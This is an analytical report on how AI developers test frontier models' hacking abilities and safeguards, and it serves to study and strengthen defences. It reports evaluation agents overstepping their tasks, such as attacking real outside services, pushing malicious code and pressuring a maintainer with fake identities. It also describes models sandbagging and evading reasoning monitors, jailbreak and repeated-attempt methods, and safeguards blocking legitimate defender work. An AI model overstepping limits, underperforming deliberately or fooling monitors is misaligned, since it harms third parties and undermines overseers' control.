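In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models appeared to believe that their targets were part of the exercise. But after studying the transcripts in more depth, it concluded that the models had discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and had acted recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but stopped the attack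 only when the evidence was unambiguous. The open connection made the harm possible, but it doesn't fully explain the models' behavior.

Meta reported a similar case in early August. It confirmed to Fortune (2026) that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a flaw in an outside service after an evaluation accidentally gave the model internet access. Irregular, which later tested Astra, had supplied the test environments to both Meta and Anthropic. It told Reuters, in a story carried by The News, that the two companies had run into exactly the same problem.

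The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs across seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the task, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

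These cases are not fully independent, because the Anthropic and Meta incidents share a supplier and Mythos 5 appears in both Anthropic's and AISI's. Only OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to get online. A more informative similarity is that some agents went beyond their task after running into difficulty. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed otherwise, and in two of Anthropic's incidents the model looked elsewhere after failing to reach its intended target. Difficulty does not fully explain the behavior, though, because some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

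### Containing the tests

AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. *It was in the system card*, a post on the personal blog onyxdigital, makes a broader version of this criticism. On July 24 Anthropic published AISI's finding that three Claude models could attack small, weakly protected company networks once inside. AISI's agents began their unauthorized actions the next day. According to the post, evaluators had measured the danger accurately but had no process for using the results to decide how to contain the next test. This argument fits Anthropic's incidents less well, since some of them happened months before the finding was published.

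OpenAI also followed up poorly after the July outage. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, criticizes the company for patching the immediate weaknesses and carrying on. OpenAI has since written clearer rules about when staff must escalate a warning and who can stop or restart a run.

OpenAI's new network controls aim to ensure that breaking into one component is not enough to reach the internet. Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it pages staff, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the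 monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

Monitors that read a model's reasoning can fail. Anthropic found that one of its newer sets of monitors would not have flagged Mythos 5's attack, because they accepted the model's written claims that nothing it touched was real. Its live monitors, which can block actions, caught the behavior reliably. OpenAI reports that Astra can control its written reasoning better than Sol can and sometimes evades monitors when told to. A closed network is a useful second barrier because it doesn't depend on what a model writes, although OpenAI's agents have gotten through one.

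Tighter containment can also make a test less realistic. An agent without internet access can't look up documentation or fetch tools, so its score may understate what an attacker could do with the agent. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* calls for an urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-release tests. AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access each time and is adding checks that tasks can be solved by the intended route.

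Refusals and classifiers lower capability scores, but some other safeguards do not. For example, a monitor that steps in only when an agent leaves its assigned target still lets the agent attack that target. Evaluators could have kept such monitors running in all of these tests with little loss of accuracy. In August the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta how it authorizes reduced guardrails during evaluations.

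### What delayed Astra

The Hugging Face incident interrupted Astra's training, although Astra was not involved in it. A separate finding about Astra's abilities then led to further restrictions.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks, including some for Astra | The incident |
| August 7 | Announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra | New capability results |
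| August 28 | Restarted a large reinforcement learning run that it had put on hold | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| September 1 | Designated Astra as Critical | Further capability tests |
| September 3 | Released Astra | It judged the safeguards sufficient |

The incident caused the two-week pause. During it, OpenAI strengthened the isolation of its research systems, attacked them to look for weaknesses and extended its monitoring.

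OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra's capabilities on the night of August 6, after several days of internal evaluations, and announced it the next day. It then extended the monitoring requirement from training and evaluations to every use of Astra with tools, and paused internal work that used the model without meeting stricter security controls. A White House official said that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra came out 27 days after the announcement, but the length of the delay is unclear because OpenAI had not given a release date beforehand.

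The hold on the large training run is harder to assign to one cause. On August 18 OpenAI gave both the incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, and said that its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI later said the larger runs it had held back were meant to train future versions of Astra, so the restart on August 28 was not a last step in preparing the model it released six days later. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

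### The honeypot test

OpenAI also built a test to see whether a model would repeat the behavior behind the incident. It took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second flag, a trap known as a honeypot, in the infrastructure around each test, where a model should know not to look. Reaching the planted flag took about as much effort as solving one of the benchmark's easier tasks.

Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the off-limits targets in 56% of runs (55.4% according to the system card). Astra never attacked them, and it solved the assigned task legitimately in 1.3% of runs. In a sample of Sol's runs, the reasoning included speculation about other agents and the possibility of contacting them 43% of the time, compared with under 4% for Astra.

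OpenAI says it did not build training exercises to target this test, although it penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. That makes the result better evidence of a general change than a score on a test Astra had practiced. But the test covers only two planted services and one kind of puzzle, and Astra may have recognized it as a test. Another evaluation put ordinary obstacles, such as access errors, in the way of office work. Astra tried to get around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol.

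An observed rate of zero also doesn't rule out rare failures. If an event never occurs in a series of independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by the number of runs, at the 95% confidence level. If OpenAI had run the test 300 times, for example, Astra could still attack the planted targets in up to 1% of runs. At that rate, about 12 of 1,200 agents would do so, and in July a message from a single agent was enough to restart the message board.

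## Testing with safeguards to find how well they hold

Once a developer knows what a model can do with few restrictions, it has to find out how much of that ability an attacker could still use after release. The developer can test each safeguard separately, which helps locate a weakness, or test them all together, which shows more realistically what users will encounter. The Frontier Model Forum notes that combined tests can also expose weaknesses that don't appear when each safeguard is tested alone, even if every safeguard works as designed.

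Developers have to measure two kinds of safeguard error, letting harmful help through and blocking legitimate work. Reducing both at once is unusually hard in cybersecurity.

### Why cyber requests are hard to sort

A consultant hired to test a company's defenses and a criminal attacking the same company can send a model identical requests. Both want to break in, gain more privileges and move to other machines. Anthropic writes that the difference is who is doing the work and with what authorization, and a model usually can't check either.

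Anthropic trains the classifiers around its Claude Fable 5 model to sort cyber requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block, until Anthropic can better limit access to known users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
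| Benign use | Fixing known flaws, analyzing logs, responding to incidents | Allow |

The boundary between the two middle categories moves over time. Anthropic wants to allow searches for flaws that other widely available models can find, and to block the rest. When a competitor releases a better model, some requests that Fable 5 should have refused become acceptable. Evaluators then have to relabel their test questions, or they will count correct answers as failures.

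Attackers can also split harmful work into parts that look innocent, or spread it across several accounts. OpenAI's threat model for Astra's safeguards covers users who combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts, products and tools into a harmful operation. A test that grades one message at a time can't detect such a plan, because each message is acceptable by itself. OpenAI therefore assesses the risk of whole operations and campaigns.

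More hopefully, the blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-5.6* that knowing about a flaw is only part of an attack, so attackers must still do much of the work themselves if safeguards stop a model from linking the parts together. Defenders can meanwhile use the model to find and fix flaws. The argument depends on classifiers that can recognize when someone is assembling an attack, and it is weaker if an attacker can do the assembly with a different model.

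### Testing the model's refusals

The simplest measure is the safe-response rate, the share of test requests that a model handles as the developer's policy requires. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a test can include requests the model should refuse, requests that call for a cautious or limited answer, and requests it should fulfill. Including all three keeps a model from earning a high score by refusing everything.

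OpenAI's cyber safety evaluation gives each run a score from 0, for a clear violation of the policy, to 1, for safe and permitted behavior. For Astra, OpenAI drew the runs from three sets of real chats and five environments in which the model acts as an agent, so the test covers what the model does as well as what it writes. OpenAI built three of the environments from records of real cyber-related use, which made them much more realistic than its earlier artificial ones.

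A high score on such a test is weak evidence that a model can resist an attacker. In an earlier version of OpenAI's evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.981 on real user data and 0.998 on artificial data. The same model refused only 59% of the requests in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks. Most people who ask about security aren't trying to trick the model, so tests based on ordinary use mainly measure how it responds to those people.

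To build the jailbreak set, OpenAI had attacker models write prompts to get past the refusals of earlier GPT models. It then ran the same fixed list of prompts on each model with the classifiers off. Astra's refusal rate was 91.5% (95% confidence interval 88.4% to 94.4%) and Sol's was 59% (53.9% to 64.1%), so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, OpenAI's choice of prompts favors Astra, because they are all attacks aimed at its predecessors rather than at Astra itself. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. This makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned to recognize one attacker's style, but Astra still has the advantage of facing attacks built for older models. That advantage is probably larger in biology, where Sol refused as few as 5.8% of the prompts in one category and Astra refused 97.3%.

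Cyber was also Astra's weakest category. Astra refused between 94.7% and 98.3% of the prompts in the four categories on biology and violence. It may have done worse on cyber because so many cyber requests have a legitimate use, which makes it harder to learn which ones to refuse.

A refusal rate of 91.5% may sound close to complete, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed is

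1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

OpenAI's multi-turn test accounts for this by using an attacker model that converses with the target, reads its answers and changes strategy, instead of replaying a fixed list of prompts. OpenAI reports results by attacker budget, the number of attempts the attacker gets. With a budget of 100, the target passes only if it gives no harmful help in any attempt. Small differences in refusal rates matter a great deal against such a persistent attacker. A model that resists 99% of independent attempts would pass about 37% of the time, while one that resists 99.9% would pass about 90% of the time.

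Astra did better on this test than earlier models. The attackers differed considerably from those OpenAI had used in training, so the result is better evidence that Astra can resist unfamiliar attacks than the result from the fixed list. Real attackers may also get fewer attempts than the test allows, because repeated attempts can draw attention to an account and get it banned.

### Testing the classifiers

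OpenAI uses two tiers of classifiers to check Astra's conversations for misuse. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity or the biological and chemical topics that OpenAI also restricts. If it does, a slower model reasons about what kind of harm the answer could cause and blocks the answer if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI also monitors activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. If these suggest harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while a separate check determines whether to block it.

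Two measures describe how well a classifier works:

recall = harmful cases flagged / all harmful cases

precision = harmful cases flagged / all cases flagged

Low recall means the classifier misses a lot of harm, and low precision means many of its alarms are false. For the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI reported recall of 80.6% in cybersecurity and 94.8% in biology. The classifiers missed about one in five harmful cyber cases in the test and about one in twenty in biology. OpenAI had filled the test with difficult cases, including borderline ones from real use and conversations that its investigators wanted the system to catch, so recall on all harmful traffic could be higher.

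OpenAI published these recall figures without precision, the share of flagged requests that are actually harmful. Precision is harder to carry over from a test to real use because it depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. On a test with 1,000 of each, it flags 800 harmful and 10 harmless requests, so its precision is about 99%. If the same classifier screens a million real requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, it flags 800 harmful and 9,990 harmless ones, so its precision is about 7%.

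Developers can lower a classifier's threshold for blocking to catch more harmful requests, but this also stops more legitimate work. Anthropic calls the harmless and low-risk requests that it blocks for this reason the "safety margin", and it made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its previous models. A comparison of two classifiers' recall should therefore include how much legitimate work each one blocks.

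Classifier results also don't automatically carry over from one model to another. Activation patterns differ between models, so OpenAI trains and tunes those classifiers separately for each.

### Testing the whole system

An attacker who gets past a model's refusals still has to get past the classifiers. Anthropic made this point in a dispute over Fable 5, after a researcher posted an apparent jailbreak. It told SecurityWeek that the researcher had only coaxed the model to continue despite its refusals, and that doing so does not disable the separate classifiers. This defense depends on the classifiers working, and only a test of the full system can show whether they would have stopped the researcher.

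Multiplying the failure rates of separate safeguards gives the failure rate of the full system only if the safeguards fail independently, and they often don't. If 8.5% of jailbreaks get past a model's refusals and 20% get past its classifiers, the calculation gives 1.7% for both, but OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that such estimates can be far too low. Its cyber classifiers caught 74.9% of harmful cases from the prompt and 79.8% from the model's output. If those checks failed independently, at least one would catch about 95% of cases, but the overall recall was only 80.6%, apparently because the two checks miss many of the same cases.

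If a classifier missed each harmful message independently 20% of the time, an attack that needed ten such messages would get them all through only about once in ten million attempts. But someone who finds a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different prohibited requests, can use it at every step. OpenAI says it concentrates on universal jailbreaks for this reason. An attack can take dozens or hundreds of turns, and finding a new trick for each would make it much slower and more expensive.

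OpenAI measured how much work an attacker could complete with a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol solved 83.6% of the tasks in CyberGym, a benchmark of practical security tasks, without the jailbreak, and 83.0% with the best jailbreak OpenAI had found and blocking turned off. This comparison was necessary because some jailbreaks make a model less capable, and therefore less useful to an attacker. With the safeguards on, the attacker could solve 10.0% of the tasks. After OpenAI made further repairs, the figure dropped to 0%.

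This measure is more informative than a refusal rate because it counts completed tasks, but the final zero applies only to that one jailbreak.

OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards by replaying old jailbreaks, trying systematic variations of them and searching automatically for new ones. Neither the old cyber jailbreaks nor the variations led to a successful exploit on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known browser-engine flaws. The search did find new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. OpenAI added protections against them and kept testing.

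One part of OpenAI's automated testing of Astra used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, equivalent to one chip running for almost 23 years. The attackers could also read Astra's reasoning and the internal rules behind its safeguards, which outsiders can't see. Because the attackers had these advantages, the searches that found no jailbreaks are stronger evidence that the safeguards hold. An ordinary attacker might have taken much longer to find the jailbreaks that did work.

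OpenAI also monitors Astra for harmful actions that nobody asked for. The monitor runs alongside the model's work, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. How much protection it gives also depends on the product. In ChatGPT and Codex, users can sometimes review a paused task and let it continue. OpenAI can't link some of the requests that developers send from their own software to one another, so for those requests the monitor can raise an alert but can't automatically pause the work. Evidence that a safeguard works in one product may therefore not apply to another.

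### Testing by outsiders

A company's own testers know its systems well, but they may overlook the same weaknesses as the colleagues who built the safeguards. Outside teams have often tested several companies' models and can recognize patterns that a single company would miss. The Frontier Model Forum says the best testers understand both cybersecurity and how to get past a model's safeguards.

Four private organizations tried to jailbreak Astra before its release. OpenAI gave them a special connection that showed which safeguard had blocked a request, so they could look for weak points more systematically than an ordinary user could. A jailbreak counted as a serious finding only if it unlocked behavior that OpenAI's policies forbid and left Astra capable enough to perform well on ExploitBench. None of the four found one that met both conditions. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that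 no jailbreaks existed, because OpenAI's own search found new ones.

AISI had much more success against earlier models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that drew out forbidden content for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. The jailbreak also worked when the model acted as an agent over many turns.

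AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in several rounds, and OpenAI repaired the safeguards after each report. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. According to OpenAI, some let the model carry out long tasks that involved finding flaws and developing exploits, apparently with little loss of skill. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected to find similar ones with further testing.

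AISI had advantages that a criminal would lack. Its testers could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor and the exact wording of its policies, and they saw immediately how the classifiers labeled each attempt. Work that took them a few hours might take an ordinary attacker far longer. But an attacker who finds a jailbreak can share it, so others may not need to find it themselves.

The results for Sol and Astra come from different models and testers, and OpenAI had trained Astra specifically to resist jailbreaks, so they don't directly conflict. Still, AISI's experience is a reason to be cautious about a round of testing that finds nothing. In December 2025, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* announced that AISI had found a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, although protections were improving.

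### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

A count of jailbreaks is a poor measure of danger if most models can be jailbroken somehow. One jailbreak might produce an explanation that is already in textbooks, while another might let a novice take over a company network. Anthropic concluded from an incident in 2026 that the industry had no consistent way to tell such cases apart, and Quartz (2026) reports that the company began working on a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak by its outcome and impact rather than only recording whether one is possible, according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

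In its draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different offensive tasks does it work on?
- How little effort and skill does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn about it?

Anthropic adds the scores and converts the total into a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing new, it gets CJS-0 regardless of its other scores.

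The score on the first question can change even if the model and the jailbreak stay the same. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak lets a model find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw became public, if no other tool could find it then. Today every security scanner can detect the flaw, so the same jailbreak would rate CJS-0. A jailbreak also scores lower if it produces many wrong answers and only an expert can pick out the right ones, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

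Adding the scores can understate some dangers. A jailbreak that works on only one flaw scores zero for breadth. If a trusted researcher has kept it confidential, it can also score zero for how easy it is to learn about, even though it might have revealed a critical, unknown flaw in software used around the world. Anthropic therefore lets reviewers raise the level but never lower it. They can also raise it if a jailbreak has no quick fix or becomes more dangerous when combined with another. This guards against underestimating a severe case, but it means two companies could rate the same jailbreak differently.

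The scale could make test results easier to compare. Findings such as "AISI found a universal jailbreak" and "four organizations found no qualifying jailbreak" currently depend on how each tester defines those terms. OpenAI says it is also working with industry partners on a common rating system.

### Blocked legitimate work and different levels of access

Stronger safeguards often block more legitimate work. In SecureBio's biology tests, Astra's safeguarded version refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. OpenAI warns that some of the good jailbreak results for GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family, may reflect a tendency to refuse too much.

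When safeguards block defenders' work, real flaws can go unrepaired. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models. Defenders often need a proof-of-concept exploit, code that shows a flaw can be exploited, to decide which flaws to fix first, but an attacker can use the same code to begin an attack.

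OpenAI's solution is to give different users different safeguards, so "Astra with safeguards" describes several configurations:

| Access to Astra | Who gets it | How the system treats cyber requests |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk | Astra refuses most dual-use requests, and monitoring takes in more context |
| Default | Most users | Astra completes 2.4% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks and 7.4% of red-teaming tasks |
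| Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders | Astra completes 92% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks and 76.9% of red-teaming tasks |

Accounts can move between these levels. If OpenAI's monitoring flags an account often enough, an automated system and sometimes a person review it. Repeated attempts to chain exploits together count against a user even if no single request breaks the rules. OpenAI may then tighten the account's limits, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or ban the account. It concedes that this approach is imprecise and will sometimes affect defenders.

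Daybreak Blue also helps show which safeguards block these tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and system card don't separate the layers for these tasks, but the company's earlier work with Sol does. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) explains that Blue removes Sol's system-level guardrails and leaves its trained refusals in place. This change raised Sol's completion rate on proof-of-concept tasks from 5% to 90%. The system-level classifiers had therefore been blocking most of this work, and Sol's own refusals stopped little of it.

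For more dangerous requests, the trained refusals did nearly all the blocking. OpenAI has a separate test of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits or bypassing authentication. Sol completed 1.5% of these by default and only 2.0% with Daybreak Blue, while Astra completed 3.5% with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI trained another model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to help some defenders with such requests. It completed 95.0% of them and is available through a more selective tier, Daybreak Red.

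These numbers show why a single refusal rate can't describe a model's safeguards. A jailbreak that defeats only the classifiers would give users access to much of Sol's ability to write proof-of-concept exploits, but to little of the help that the advanced test covers.

Wider access also lets attackers pose as defenders or take over a defender's account instead of jailbreaking the default version. The Frontier Model Forum warns that applicants can fake credentials, that people change jobs and that even legitimate organizations can have malicious insiders. OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts in its threat model for Astra. Since September 1, it has required individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, which make accounts harder to steal but can't stop an approved user from misusing the model. For Daybreak accounts, OpenAI's vetting of users replaces part of the protection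 that the classifiers would otherwise provide, but jailbreak tests don't measure how well OpenAI does that vetting.

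## What the difference between the two results shows

After testing a model with and without its safeguards, a developer has two scores to compare. Let C be the score without safeguards and S the score with them, on the same tasks and checkpoint and with the same tools and budget. The measured reduction is the share of C that disappears:

measured reduction = (C − S) / C

In an invented example, a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks without safeguards. With the safeguards on, a tester who tries to get around them can make it solve only 6. The safeguards reduce the number of tasks solved by (60 − 6) / 60 = 90%.

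Getting from that number to a decision about release takes several steps. The result of 60 shows that the model has the ability. If only the safeguards changed between the tests, they caused the drop to 6. The developer then has to argue that real attackers won't do much better than the tester did, and that the harm they could still do, called the residual risk, is acceptable. The formula covers only the drop, so the last two steps need other evidence.

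The percentage reduction doesn't show how much ability remains. A model that goes from 10 tasks to 1 also has a 90% reduction, but an attacker can do far less with it. The percentage also doesn't show which tasks remain. OpenAI's worst-case scenarios for GPT-6 Astra include a "wormable" exploit, which spreads from machine to machine by itself, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. If one of the six remaining tasks were to write such an exploit, a 90% reduction would not be very reassuring. With only 100 tasks, S could plausibly be from about 3% to 12%, so even if C were exactly 60%, the reduction could be from about 80% to 95%.

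The CyberGym test of GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to isolating the effect of the safeguards. With the same model, tasks and jailbreak, the share of tasks solved fell from 83.0% to 10.0% when the safeguards were on, a relative reduction of 88% that is attributable to the blocking.

### What can spoil the comparison

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that attack success rates can be compared only if they describe quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They give the example of a medical trial that compares three-year survival under an old treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Adding patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison still wouldn't show which treatment was better.

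A difference in budget causes the same problem. On the AI Security Institute's corporate range, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with a small token budget and about 16 with a large one. If someone had mistaken the smaller run for a test with safeguards, the formula would have given a 39% reduction due entirely to the budget. The number of attempts matters too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) found that one jailbreak method led another by 32 percentage points on a small open model, but trailed it by 50 points after they changed how many answers and separate searches the methods could use.

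Measuring C and S on the same checkpoint is hard because C often comes from a helpful-only variant and S from the ordinary model. The two models should at least start from the same checkpoint, though the extra training may still have changed the model's skills.

A low S may only mean that the attackers were weak. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench fell to zero when testers relied on old jailbreaks, which would be a 100% reduction, but that zero doesn't account for the new jailbreaks that OpenAI found in its own search.

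Some published pairs of scores measure something other than C and S, though they look similar. Astra completed 92% of proof-of-concept exploit tasks with Daybreak Blue and 2.4% by default, which would be a 97% reduction if these scores were C and S. But Blue keeps some safeguards in place, so C could be higher than 92%. OpenAI ran these tasks to see whether safeguards get in the way of defensive work, so the 2.4% is the rate for users who ask openly, and a determined attacker might achieve a higher one.

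Poor elicitation makes C too low and the percentage reduction misleading. Suppose better agent software would raise C from 60 to 80 and leave S at 6. The reduction would rise from 90% to 92.5%, so the safeguards would look slightly better even though the model had turned out to be more dangerous in the hands of anyone who gets around them. The Frontier Model Forum points out that developers have no standard way to elicit capability, which makes it hard to compare results across companies.

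The grader can also create or hide a difference. Nguyen and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. The attack's success rate was 96.0% when the grader only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. On one model, 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English. A test that requires a working exploit avoids this problem.

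### What each combination of scores supports

In this table, "high" means high enough to matter for the developer's capability threshold.

| C (no safeguards) | S (with safeguards) | Likely meaning | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Attackers can reach much of a dangerous ability | Hold the release or restrict access, repair the safeguards and test again |
| High | Low | The safeguards stop most of what the testers tried | Release if the testers were strong; protect the weights and keep looking for jailbreaks |
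| Low | Low | The model lacks the ability, or neither test brought it out | Release with lighter safeguards, after checking the elicitation |
| Low | High | The results contradict each other | Find the error before deciding |

When both scores are low, a developer learns almost nothing about the safeguards from S, because they had little to block. The developer can't rely on that result later if the model becomes more capable. Both scores could also be low because the model underperformed on purpose. OpenAI told Astra to do this on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes.

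If S is higher than C, C is wrong, since safeguards shouldn't make a model more skilled. The developer should treat S as the minimum for C until it finds the cause. This can happen in practice, as when Astra's helpful-only variant did worse than the standard model on one protein test.

A developer also needs to know what attackers can already do without the model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends checking whether a model does key parts of an attack significantly better than other available resources. In the invented example, the safeguarded model adds little danger if free tools can already solve the six remaining tasks, but even six may be too many if nothing else can solve them.

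### Repeated attempts

Astra's 8.5% failure rate on the fixed set of cyber jailbreaks would give an attacker about a 59% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts. More generally, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.085 and 50 attempts, the chance rises to about 99%.

The formula assumes that every request is equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. Suppose that, out of 100 requests, 10 succeed on 67% of attempts and the other 90 on only 2%. The average is still 8.5%, but after ten attempts at each request, only about 26 of the 100 would have succeeded, because most of the extra attempts go to requests that rarely succeed. The 59% figure would be far too high for a typical request and too low for the ten that usually succeed. An attacker who can choose requests would look for those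 ten.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how the chance of success varies across requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of under 2 percentage points, compared with about 12 for a simpler method. They also found that an attack with a lower success rate than another on the first attempt can have a higher one by the fifteenth. A developer that tests each jailbreak only once could therefore defend against the wrong one first.

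Real attempts also affect one another. An attacker may do better over time by adjusting the prompt after each refusal, or may make no progress by repeating a failed idea. Even repetition can succeed against a weak model, though. Nguyen and colleagues sent the same 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times each with no jailbreak. Their stricter grader counted at least one success on half of the requests. However, some of the answers were incoherent or off topic, and the chance of at least one grading error grows with the number of attempts. A grader that wrongly reports success 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 answers.

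OpenAI built the jailbreak set to be difficult and warns that results on it don't represent ordinary use, so the 8.5% is not the share of real harmful requests that succeed, let alone the share of all conversations that lead to harm. The same system card reports another 8.5%, for attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. The security company Gray Swan estimated that figure across 15 attempts per scenario, so it already accounts for repeated attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would succeed about 0.6% of the time.

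Other safeguards lower the chance that an attempt succeeds. If classifiers cut that chance to 1.7%, for example, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would fall to about 16%.

Account bans limit how many attempts an attacker gets. Suppose each failed attempt has a 20% chance of leading to a ban. An attacker with one account would then succeed before losing it about 32% of the time, however patient they were:

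0.085 / (1 − 0.915 × 0.8) ≈ 32%

With three accounts, the figure rises to about 68%. Bans therefore work only as well as the checks that keep people from opening new accounts.

### When the score without safeguards matters more

S applies to an attacker who has to go through the developer's product. For someone who steals the weights, the relevant score is C, which may be too low if the thief also trains the model to hack better. Groups able to steal well-guarded weights are likely to be skilled at using them too. Yet the Frontier Model Forum notes that company frameworks generally don't set thresholds for what highly skilled, well-resourced attackers could do with a model.

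If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody has to steal them, and the developer can't take them back when someone removes the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) covers only models that people reach through the developer's own service. Part of its argument is that no outsider seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards, which would not hold for open weights. A developer could instead argue that an open model strengthens society's defenses enough to outweigh the misuse. That argument needs evidence about how quickly defenders can fix flaws, which neither C nor S provides.

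A developer can also try to lower C itself, by removing dangerous material from the training data or making the model unlearn it. This would help even if someone stole the model. But defenders need much of the same knowledge, and Clymer and colleagues report that people can get around current unlearning methods.

Results for trusted users fall between the two scores. With Daybreak Blue, Astra completes most proof-of-concept exploit tasks but very few of the advanced requests. A developer therefore needs a separate S for each level of access and each kind of task.

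A model may attack a system on its own initiative, without anyone jailbreaking it. The danger then depends on what the model can do, how often it oversteps, and whether monitoring and network barriers stop it. A developer can measure overstepping with and without a safeguard, but the percentage reduction can be misleading here too. In simulated office work, OpenAI counted how often models leaked data, made unauthorized purchases or caused similar trouble. Instructions about when to ask for the user's approval cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. The rate fell by 57% for Sol and only 12% for Astra, although Astra caused trouble less often both with and without the instructions.

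### From an attacker's effort to an estimate of risk

Clymer and colleagues go beyond test scores and estimate the harm that remains with safeguards in place. They measure how much extra time an attacker needs because of the safeguards, then estimate how many attackers would give up. They present this as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Their example uses a hypothetical developer, and parts of it concern pathogens instead of hacking.

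The developer first asks a red team to get answers to a set of harmful requests. For each tester, it plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. When a tester's account would have been banned, the developer tells the tester and adds a time penalty. It doesn't ban the account, because that would leave the tester less time to look for jailbreaks. A second team determines the size of the penalty by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

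Experts then estimate how many people attempt the attack each year (a), the damage from each success (D) and how long people keep trying. If p(t) is the chance of success after time t, and f(t) describes how attackers' time is distributed, then

yearly risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

The developer calculates this once for a world without the model and once for a world with the safeguarded model. The difference is the risk the model adds. The red team's results change p(t) because an attacker facing safeguards takes longer to reach the same chance of success.

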